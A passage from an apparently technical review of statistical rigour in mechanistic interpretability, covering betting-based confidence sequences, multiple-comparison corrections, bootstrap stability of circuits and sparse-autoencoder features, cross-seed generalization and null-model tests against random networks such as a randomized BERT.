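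If the true average is m, the score minus m averages zero and no betting strategy can expect a profit. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of ever multiplying one's wealth by 20 in such a fair game is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds whenever the researcher stops, so the method needs no further correction for repeated looks. If the true average is not m, sensible bets make money, fastest when the scores vary little.

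For example, suppose every score is 0.97, the candidate is 0.90 and the stake is always 0.5. The wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 1.035 per test and passes 20 after 88 tests. The Hoeffding sequence would need nearly 2,000 tests to rule out 0.90.

Asiaee limits the stake to between −0.5 and 0.5 and adjusts it after every test in the direction that would have won. The table shows the results for five IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small, with a limit of 2,000 tests and 95% confidence.

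| Circuit | Tests to certify 0.90, betting | Tests to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Tests to certify 0.95, betting | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 110 | not reached | 840 | 0.964 |
| 7 heads | 118 | not reached | 1,545 | 0.959 |
| 9 heads | 104 | 1,973 | 413 | 0.970 |
| 11 heads | 104 | 1,954 | 369 | 0.971 |
| 13 heads | 102 | 1,875 | 357 | 0.972 |

The Hoeffding sequence didn't certify 0.95 for any of the circuits.

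Asiaee also certified simplified versions of the network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In each test, every unit had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image. For the version that kept only the 256 most variable units, certifying 90% agreement with the full network took 64 tests with betting and 1,141 with Hoeffding. Another 256-unit version merged units using learned linear maps instead of just deleting some. Certifying 90% agreement for that version took 93 tests with betting and 1,219 with Hoeffding, while certifying 95% took 342 and 9,849.

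Asiaee summarises the saving as a factor of 10 to 30, but the comparison is with a very loose method. A researcher who can commit to a large number of tests in advance may do about as well with the textbook interval. Betting is most useful when each test takes a lot of resources and someone will monitor the results as they come in.

Asiaee also measured how often the intervals contain the true value, using 500 repeated studies in each setting. In the most demanding setting, the program checked the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a value fixed beforehand. The betting intervals contained the true value in 99.2% of runs at a nominal level of 99%, 96.6% at 95%, and 93.0% at 90%, so coverage exceeded the nominal level each time. The Hoeffding intervals contained the true value in every run, which means they were wider than necessary. All these runs used independent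 tests on one simplified digit network, so they don't show how the intervals perform with clustered prompts.

### Steering tests towards failures

After seeing a few failures, a researcher may run more tests of the same kind. A plain average of the results then reflects the mix of tests the researcher chose rather than the claim's target distribution. Suppose 5% of the interventions in the target distribution are of a kind that makes a circuit fail 60% of the time, and the circuit fails on 1% of the rest. The true failure rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 4%. If half of the researcher's tests are of the failure-prone kind, the plain average will be about 30%.

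Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each score by the test's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the steered one. The weight is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for the troublesome kind and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for the rest. The expected average becomes 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.9, which is again about 4%. The researcher can change the steering as results come in, but has to choose the steering for each test before seeing that test's score.

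Weights can become very large when some tests are very unlikely under the steered distribution. Asiaee therefore draws a fraction 1 − α of the tests from the target distribution and the remaining α from the steered one, which keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α). With α at 0.3, the largest possible weight is about 1.43. Hoeffding's margin grows by the same factor, so reaching a given width takes about twice as many tests. The betting method can require fewer extra tests because it adapts to how much the weighted scores vary.

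In Asiaee's experiments, steering required a higher median number of tests than ordinary random sampling in both tasks. The first task was to show that a simplified digit network with an estimated fidelity of about 0.55 had a fidelity below 0.70. Over five runs of each method, the median was 88 tests with random sampling, 118 with steering based on past failures and 201 with a fixed steering rule. The second task was to certify that another network with a fidelity of about 0.92 was above 0.90, and the medians were 1,217, 3,800 and 1,708 respectively. Asiaee concludes that steering is better suited to finding failures than to certifying high fidelity. But its median was higher even in the first task, although steering based on past failures needed fewer tests than random sampling in three of the five runs. Failures were also very common in that task, so there was little need to search for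 them. Steering might do better when failures are rare, which these experiments didn't test.

### Comparing two circuits on the same prompts

Some prompts are hard for almost any circuit. If a researcher tests two circuits on the same prompts with the same interventions, this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. The squared standard error of the average difference is

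SE² = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

where Var is the variance of each circuit's scores and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if the circuits tend to do well on the same prompts. With separate prompts for each circuit, the last term disappears and the error is larger.

Suppose two circuits' average scores differ by 0.010 over 500 prompts, and each circuit's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the researcher ran the circuits on different prompts, the 95% margin of error is 0.012, so the difference could be chance. If both were run on the same prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the margin is 0.006, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Miller calls the reduction in error from using the same prompts "free", since the researcher only has to keep the individual scores. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates paired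 and clustered errors from a table with one row per item, and the same calculations work for circuits.

Pairing doesn't help with Hoeffding's formula because the formula uses only the range of the scores. A difference can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so its margin is twice that of a single score, however closely the two circuits agree. In the digit experiment, Asiaee compared merging units down to 256 with keeping 256 chosen at random. The difference was 0.033, with a margin of 0.067 under Hoeffding and 0.016 under betting, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

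### Testing 144 heads at once

A researcher who tests each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads at the 5% level should expect about seven false positives (144 × 0.05 = 7.2) if no head has any effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be over 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted chance of error by the number of tests. For 144 heads, each interval uses δ = 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, and the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is at most 5%. This holds even if the results for different heads are correlated, as they will be when all heads share the same prompts. Hoeffding's margin becomes √(ln(5,760)/ln(40)) = 1.53 times as wide, so a margin of 0.05 takes about 1,730 tests per head instead of 740. The textbook interval becomes about 1.8 times as wide. With betting, the wealth has to reach 2,880 instead of 20. In the example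 with scores of 0.97, that takes 232 tests instead of 88.

The error margin widens slowly as the number of candidates grows. There are 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and correcting for all of them would make Hoeffding's margin only 2.1 times as wide as for a single set. Counting the candidates is harder, because the count should include the circuits, layers and scoring methods that researchers tried but left out of the paper.

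Bonferroni can be too strict for exploratory scans, where a few false leads do little harm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It uses each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and counts every result up to and including that one as significant. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), an audit of models trained on gene activity, applied the procedure to 95 tests, and 63 remained significant. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, call for similar methods for circuits, since researchers may screen thousands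 of neurons and many current findings rest on small sets of examples.

Another remedy is to choose heads on one set of data and measure them on another. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, did this with a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Huang ablated all 144 heads on 100 examples, picked the five with the largest effects and measured those five on another 100 examples. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), which cuts the probability by about a third. Because the second set wasn't used to choose the heads, the interval needs no correction for having picked the top five. The heads ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.974, so selecting the top five probably exaggerated their effects very little. The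 exaggeration can be much larger in smaller or noisier studies.

### Where a narrow interval misleads

The IOI circuits with 3 and 13 heads were certified at a recovery of 0.90 after 110 and 102 tests, respectively. These counts are similar mainly because of how the method works, so they are weak evidence that the other ten heads hardly matter. With the stake limited to 0.5, even a perfect score multiplies the wealth by only 1.05 per test when the candidate is 0.90, so no circuit can pass in fewer than 62 tests. The full digit network compared with itself took 64. Both IOI circuits were far enough above the threshold to finish soon after that minimum. At a threshold of 0.95, the counts were 840 and 357, which separates the circuits much better. All five circuits in the experiment passed at both thresholds, so a certificate can't show which list of heads is right.

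The choice of interventions can matter far more than the margin. When the chance of a swap rose from 10% to 50%, the fidelity of the digit network with the 256 most variable units fell by 0.301, compared with a margin of 0.046. The version with 128 units fell from 0.917 to 0.493. These are very different tests, since the change raises the average number of swapped units in the 256-unit version from about 26 to 128. None of the simplified networks reached 0.90 at 50%. At 10%, even a version with 256 randomly chosen units was certified after 249 tests, so the certificate means little without a comparison to a random choice of units.

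Clipping, which the guarantees rely on, can reverse a ranking. Suppose one circuit recovers 0.95 of the clean behaviour on every prompt, and another recovers 0.8 on half of the prompts and 1.2 on the other half. The second circuit has the higher average before clipping, at 1.0, but clipping at 1 lowers its average to 0.9, below the first circuit's 0.95. Both averages are valid, but they measure different quantities, so each needs its own interval.

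Asiaee defends clipping on the grounds that extreme scores often come from interventions that put the network in an unnatural state. Extreme scores can also arise because recovery is a ratio. When the clean and corrupted runs score almost the same, the denominator is close to zero and tiny changes produce huge values. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* had one such case with the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where resampling alone could shift the faithfulness score by about 122 points. Clipping would keep those scores in range without making them meaningful. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids the ratio in its main results by reporting the fraction of cases in which the patched model still ranks the right answer above the wrong one. This fraction lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores the size of the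 effect. Researchers who clip should at least report how many scores fell outside the range on each side.

An interval for the average doesn't show how much results vary between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, where its score can be well above 100% or below 0%. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Testing more prompts would narrow the interval around the average but wouldn't reduce this spread. A study that claims to explain how the model handles typical sentences should therefore report both the interval and the spread.

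The most basic risk is measuring the wrong thing precisely. Huang found that an existing program meant to ablate single heads instead zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. Across the 144 heads, its results correlated at only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Running the faulty program on more prompts would have produced narrow intervals around effects that don't belong to any single head.

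Even when measured correctly, a faithfulness score can be higher for the worse of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found cases where the higher-scoring of two equal-sized circuits reproduced substantially less of the model's behaviour on new data, even when the faithfulness test and the later check used the same kind of intervention. A paired comparison with a narrow interval would not reveal this, because the worse circuit really does have the higher score.

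## Measuring how stable a finding is

A confidence interval around a circuit's score treats the circuit as fixed. But the circuit came from a search through thousands of components, and the search might have found a different circuit with slightly different prompts. Researchers can test this by rerunning the whole search many times, changing something such as the prompts, and comparing the resulting circuits.

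### Rerunning the search

When only one set of prompts is available, the bootstrap imitates drawing new ones. For a study with 1,000 prompts, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Run the complete search on the new set, including scoring the components, averaging the scores and deciding which components to keep.
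3. Repeat both steps about 100 times to get 100 circuits.
4. Compare every pair of circuits.

Step 2 has to include the search, since retesting the original circuit would only give another interval for its score. If the claim is meant to cover new sentence templates, step 1 should draw whole templates instead of single prompts.

Rerunning an experiment with paraphrased prompts shows whether the finding depends on the original wording. Changing a setting, such as taking the median score instead of the mean, shows whether it depends on choices that aren't part of the claim. Retraining an SAE or the network itself with a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, shows whether the finding depends on chance.

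### The coefficient of variation and the Jaccard index

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. If removing a connection lowers the logit difference by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across prompts, the CV is 0.5. If the standard deviation were 0.06, the CV would be 1.5, and the effect would probably have the opposite sign on many prompts. The CV has no units, so it can be used to compare the stability of strong and weak connections, but it becomes very large when the mean is close to zero.

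An average can be known precisely even when the coefficient of variation (CV) across prompts is high. With n independent prompts, the relative standard error of the average is CV/√n, so a CV of 1.5 gives an error of 5% with 900 prompts.

For comparing circuits, the usual measure is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of connections, or edges, that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

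J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits with 20 edges each that share 14 have 20 + 20 − 14 = 26 distinct edges in total, so their index is 14/26, or 0.54, even though each shares 70% of its edges with the other. They would have to share at least 18 edges to reach 0.8. By comparison, two random sets of 20 edges from the 32,491 in GPT-2 Small would have an expected index of about 0.0003.

### How fast methods approximate patching

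Patching every edge of GPT-2 Small separately on 1,000 prompts takes about 65 million runs of the model, with two runs per edge per prompt. Most automated searches therefore estimate the effects of patching from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an internal value changes slightly, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all internal values.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the gradient on the clean prompt by the difference between the edge's corrupted and clean values. The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the edge's value. Suppose instead that the output is the square of the value, which is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Patching would change the output from 9 to 1, an effect of −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so EAP estimates 6 × (−2) = −12.

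EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted states. One version moves the model's input step by step from clean to corrupted, and another does the same with the internal activations. A variant called clean-corrupted needs less computation because it averages the gradients at the two ends only. In the example, that gives (6 + 2)/2 × (−2) = −8, which is exact for a square but isn't in general.

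### A study of how much circuits vary

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reports the most thorough test of these methods. The models were GPT-2 Small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one trained further to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model has to give a later year than the one in the prompt.

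They first patched every edge of GPT-2 Small exactly, one prompt at a time, on IOI and Greater-Than. The effect of a typical edge had a CV of about 0.5 across prompts, while EAP's estimates often had a CV above 1. EAP's scores were generally smaller and varied less in absolute terms, but they varied more relative to their average.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the signal for any one edge is weak compared with the noise. That fairly describes a single prompt, but averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise. The final circuit is unstable because many edges have average scores close to the cut-off, so small changes push them in or out.

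They then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, on new datasets from the same general source, and on paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
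| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The coefficient of variation of the index was 0.335 for the bootstrap and about 0.13 for the other two. The agreement prompts were too simple to paraphrase, so the last average covers fewer cases. For the five combinations with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

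Redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording while the specific edges vary with sampling. But the experiments may have differed in some other way. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for Llama gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a large gap. Many of the bootstrap circuits were poor descriptions of the model, so their low overlap may be weak evidence about the stability of circuits that work.

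The results for changed settings are harder to dismiss. In Llama Instruct, the team tried seven combinations of estimator, averaging rule and patching method, and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. On Greater-Than, the typical circuit had 28 edges. Another combination found a circuit with 10 edges and shared only 3 with the typical one, for an index of 0.086, but the two circuits disagreed with the full model on similar shares of prompts, 19% and 20%. On IOI, the lowest index was 0.071, from a single shared edge, but all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

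The circuits found also depend on how the prompts are corrupted. When the team added random noise to GPT-2 Small's inputs, the circuits changed with the amount of noise, and their overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. Each amplitude defines a different estimand, as each swap rate does in Asiaee's digit experiment, so any claim about these circuits should include the amplitude.

The results also overlapped considerably. The team collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small while varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, so more than 98% were left out every time. The most common edge was in 91.5% of the circuits, and 94 edges were in at least 30%. A list of edges with these frequencies is more informative than any one of the 330 circuits.

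Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations in the table reaches this threshold under the bootstrap, and the GPT-2 Small circuit for IOI does not. Their study covers only the EAP family of methods and three tasks with clear-cut rules, so other methods may do better or worse.

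### What the overlap leaves out

A fixed threshold doesn't account for circuit size. If two circuits have three edges each and share two, their index is 0.5. If they have 30 edges each and share 29, it is 0.94. In Llama Instruct, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges across the seven settings, and the CV of the bootstrap index was 0.76. The agreement circuits had 16 to 25 edges, and the CV was 0.16. Researchers with very small circuits should report how many edges changed as well as the index.

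The Jaccard index also falls when two circuits differ in size, even if one contains the other. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 20-edge one, their index is only 0.5. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models so that fewer connections carry a behaviour, therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies within the larger. For IOI circuits from different seeds, the median Jaccard index was 0.53 but the median containment was 0.93. The searches had mostly found the same edges but differed in how many others they included.

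The index also counts every edge equally, however small its effect. A weighted version weights each edge by its effect and divides the total weight of the shared edges by the total weight of all edges in either circuit. The two circuits that share 14 of their 20 edges have an ordinary index of 0.54, regardless of which edges matter most. If each circuit's edges have a total weight of 100 and the shared edges account for 95 of it, the weighted index is 95/105, or 0.90. If the shared edges account for 40, it is 40/160, or 0.25.

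No version of the index can detect a biased method. A program that always returned the first 20 edges in the network would score a perfect 1.0. More realistically, the faulty ablation code that Huang discovered would make the same mistake on every resampled dataset and might well select the same wrong heads each time. High stability shows that a result doesn't depend on the particular sample, but showing that the result is right requires other evidence, such as exact patching of the selected edges.

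### Noise and real differences between prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher followed up an earlier version of the study by Méloux and colleagues in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), and found that some of the instability comes from the estimator. EAP-IG gives equal weight to every step between the clean and corrupted input, even steps in which the edge's value hardly changes. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the edge's value changes in that step. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Across four models and three tasks, the circuits from CEAP overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG did, and were about as faithful.

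More data also helps. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) ran 20 searches per image class in vision models, using 8 to 128 images at a time. The average overlap rose each time the number of images increased.

Neither remedy removes variation that exists in the network itself. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small, and the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. They also saw template-dependent circuits on IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M, a similarly sized model from the research group EleutherAI.

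A search that averages over such a mixture can easily look noisy. If a resampled dataset contains more prompts from one group, that group's edges rise in the ranking and the circuit changes. Running the search separately for each template fixes this. If the circuits are stable within templates but differ between them, the variation is a finding about the model, and the claim should name the templates it covers. The CV of 0.5 for exact patching is also real variation of this kind, because the network itself adds no randomness.

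Wu and colleagues go further and argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. This seems too pessimistic as a general conclusion. In their example, many templates shared two groups of circuits, and a claim could cover each group. But a researcher would still have to test a new template before assuming it belongs to either group.

### Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features

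An SAE adds another source of randomness because its training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. Each SAE had 32,768 features.

The order of the features in an SAE is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair up features across SAEs. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstructed activations. For each type of direction, they used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with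 a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the features were shared across seeds, and for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So an interpretable feature can depend on the seed, and a feature's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the concept.

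Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reporting a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active at a time. This figure is the average similarity of the paired features, not the share above a threshold. The average would be 0.80 if, for example, 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.53. They also used a smaller SAE and a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Their result shows what careful tuning can achieve and doesn't contradict the 42%.

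Both teams used TopK SAEs and only a few seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each feature reappears. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features more often responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

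Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%. One likely reason is that some features lie in a small shared space that an SAE can represent with several different sets of directions. The unstable features of one SAE spanned nearly the same space as those of another, even though the individual directions differed. A claim about the whole space could therefore be stable even when a claim about any single feature in it is not.

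Agreement between runs can be low even when the features are accurate. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with room for 160. The SAEs' average similarity was 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to one another, because the spare features gave each run several good ways to represent the same thing.

High agreement can also come with lower accuracy. In the GPT-2 experiments, an older type of SAE had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about the same number of active features. Choosing between them by stability alone would favour the less accurate one.

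Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict which features are stable from a single run. In Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable across three seeds when 64 were active at a time, but only 3% were when 256 were active. Using six statistics from one run with 64 active features, they could rank a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. Ranking features only by how often they were active worked 61% of the time. The best single predictor of stability was having many similar features nearby, though they had expected the opposite.

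The test left out features that reappeared in one of the other two runs but not both, so the ranking would be less reliable on a complete SAE. The ranking also depends on rescaling the statistics for each model family. On GPT-2 Small it was right 77% of the time with rescaling and 41% without, which is worse than guessing.

### Whether a finding carries over to other networks

A finding can pass every test on one network and still be an accident of how that network was trained. Across five retrainings of GPT-2 Small with different seeds, the smallest sufficient set of IOI heads always contained two heads, but other models vary more. *The price of knowing how a network computes* also examined ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in their seed. All ten choose the right name on 91 to 99% of prompts. The smallest set of heads found to carry the answer contained one head in two runs,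 two heads in four runs, three heads in three runs and five heads in one run. The best single head was enough on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another. The claim that one head carries the answer would therefore hold for only some of the runs.

Heads in the same layer are interchangeable at the start of training, so heads that do the same job can end up in different positions in different training runs. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) looked for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. Three models trained with different seeds had no induction head in the same position, a Jaccard index of 0.00. When the three started from a model that already had induction heads, the index was 0.83 to 0.87. It is therefore reasonable to compare head positions between a model and its fine-tuned versions, but not between models trained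 from scratch.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two networks can correspond. They can do the same job, emerge at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. A finding may carry over in some of these respects but not others, so researchers who claim that a finding generalizes should specify which respects they mean.

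Trott tested two of them on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. These heads nearly always emerged after about 1,000 training steps. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and became more specialised. Their location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same pattern for heads that help resolve ambiguous words. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so whether they have the same function in every model remains untested.

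How well heads match also depends on depth. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small language models in 26 configurations, with up to 50 seeds each, and matched every head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models generally, the middle layers were the least stable. Training with weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large, made the heads more consistent with almost no effect on performance.

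Networks can also perform the same computation but divide it up differently. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compared the parts of the activations that matter for IOI in six models from four families. After removing what the task and the templates alone would explain, the strongest correlations between models averaged 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled. This is clear evidence of shared structure, but the match is far from perfect.

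To claim that a mechanism carries over to another network, a researcher needs a rule for what counts as a replication, ideally fixed before looking at that network. A good example is the rule in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which counts a link in the circuit as replicated if the same intervention changes the output in the same direction, the interval for the effect excludes zero, and a matched control has no clear effect. In one test, disabling 24 heads thought to suppress the answer raised the model's margin by 1.90 (interval 1.12 to 2.67), while disabling 24 random heads raised it by 0.12. The rule tests whether the other network has the same kind of mechanism, even if the heads differ in location or number.

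## Comparing a finding with what chance or a random network would give

Even if a finding is precise and stable, the same method might give it for a network that has learned nothing. To check for this, researchers can run the method on a null model, a comparison system that lacks the claimed mechanism, and see whether the real network's result is clearly different.

### From the dead salmon to a random language model

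In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon and compared the signal while it was shown photographs with the signal at rest. They tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, and 16 differed at p < 0.001. Chance alone would produce about eight on average, and more in some scans, because neighbouring voxels share noise and tend to cross the threshold together. After the team corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 67 had not used such a correction.

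*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with Google's language model BERT, with all its trained weights replaced by random ones. The team ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion, and some did at p < 0.05. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted better than chance whether a review was positive.

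A multiple-comparison correction should remove the correlations, because they are individually weak and come from many tests. It doesn't account for the probe's accuracy, which may not be due to chance. A random BERT gives each word a random vector, but the vector is the same each time the word appears. The average over a sentence therefore still carries information about which words the sentence contains, and a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews. That information comes from the reviews, and the random network only preserves it. A researcher has to compare the trained network with random ones to discover this.

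### Testing a result against random networks

The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works for any method that produces a score:

1. Choose a null model that keeps the network's architecture but lacks the mechanism in question, for example the same network with random weights.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record its score.
3. Create B copies of the null model, each with its own random draw, and run the whole method on every copy. If the researcher picked the best layer in the trained network, the program has to pick the best layer in each copy too.
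4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

The formula treats the trained network as one more draw from the null. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) uses the same formula to test which parts of an input matter to a model's prediction.

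In an invented example, a sentiment probe reaches 80% accuracy on a trained network, and the researcher also runs it on 20 random copies. If the copies score between 66% and 78%, none matches the trained network, so p = 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy instead reaches 81%, p = 2/21, or 0.095. With 20 copies, the finding is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the trained network scores higher than every copy. With 100 copies, it can be significant even if four copies match or exceed the trained network's score, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099.

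Twenty copies are too few for a researcher who tests many parts of the network. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 copies to reach. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, it takes at least 2,879. A researcher can use fewer copies by comparing the highest score among the trained network's layers or heads with the highest score in each copy. This comparison already accounts for testing many parts, so it needs no separate correction.

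The random copies are also a better baseline than guessing for the size of the effect. If they average 72% in the example, the trained network beats guessing by 30 percentage points but beats the copies by only 8, and the 8 points reflect what training added.

Even if the null randomises all the weights, a test at the 5% level still lets through up to one in 20 of the findings that training had nothing to do with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore overstates the case when it says that no dead salmon artifacts can remain under such a null.

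### Which null model to use

Each null model removes something different, so beating one of them supports a different conclusion from beating another.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| Trained word vectors, random layers above them | Is the information already in the word vectors? |
| A few blocks of layers reset to random weights | Do those particular layers contribute? |
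| Activations put through a random rotation | Does the finding depend on individual neurons? |
| Labels shuffled among the examples | Could the probe have reached this score by chance? |
| A checkpoint from early in training | Had the network already learned this by then? |
| Random circuits of the same size | Is this set of components better than an arbitrary one? |

A null can also be useless for a particular method. Rotating the activations preserves all distances and angles between them, so a standard linear probe trained on the rotated activations will do just as well. The rotation does mix the individual neurons together, so it is a good test of a claim that one neuron responds to one concept. The random BERT would have passed a shuffled-label test, because its activations contain information about the reviews and a probe would do better with the real labels than with shuffled ones.

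A probe may also score well because it learns the task itself, rather than because the network represents the property. A control task tests for this by giving every word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the arbitrary labels, its high score on parts of speech mostly reflects its capacity to memorise. If it scores only 60% on the arbitrary labels, the 97% is more informative about the network.

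Several of these nulls take little compute. Rotating activations or shuffling labels requires no new network, and resetting a few blocks takes seconds. A method with its own training stage, such as an SAE, takes much more compute because the researcher has to repeat that training for every random copy.

### What remains of three probing results

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies each.

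The first is the sentiment task, this time with 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so BERT may well represent sentiment there, but this test was too weak to confirm it. The result shows that high probe accuracy is not enough evidence by itself.

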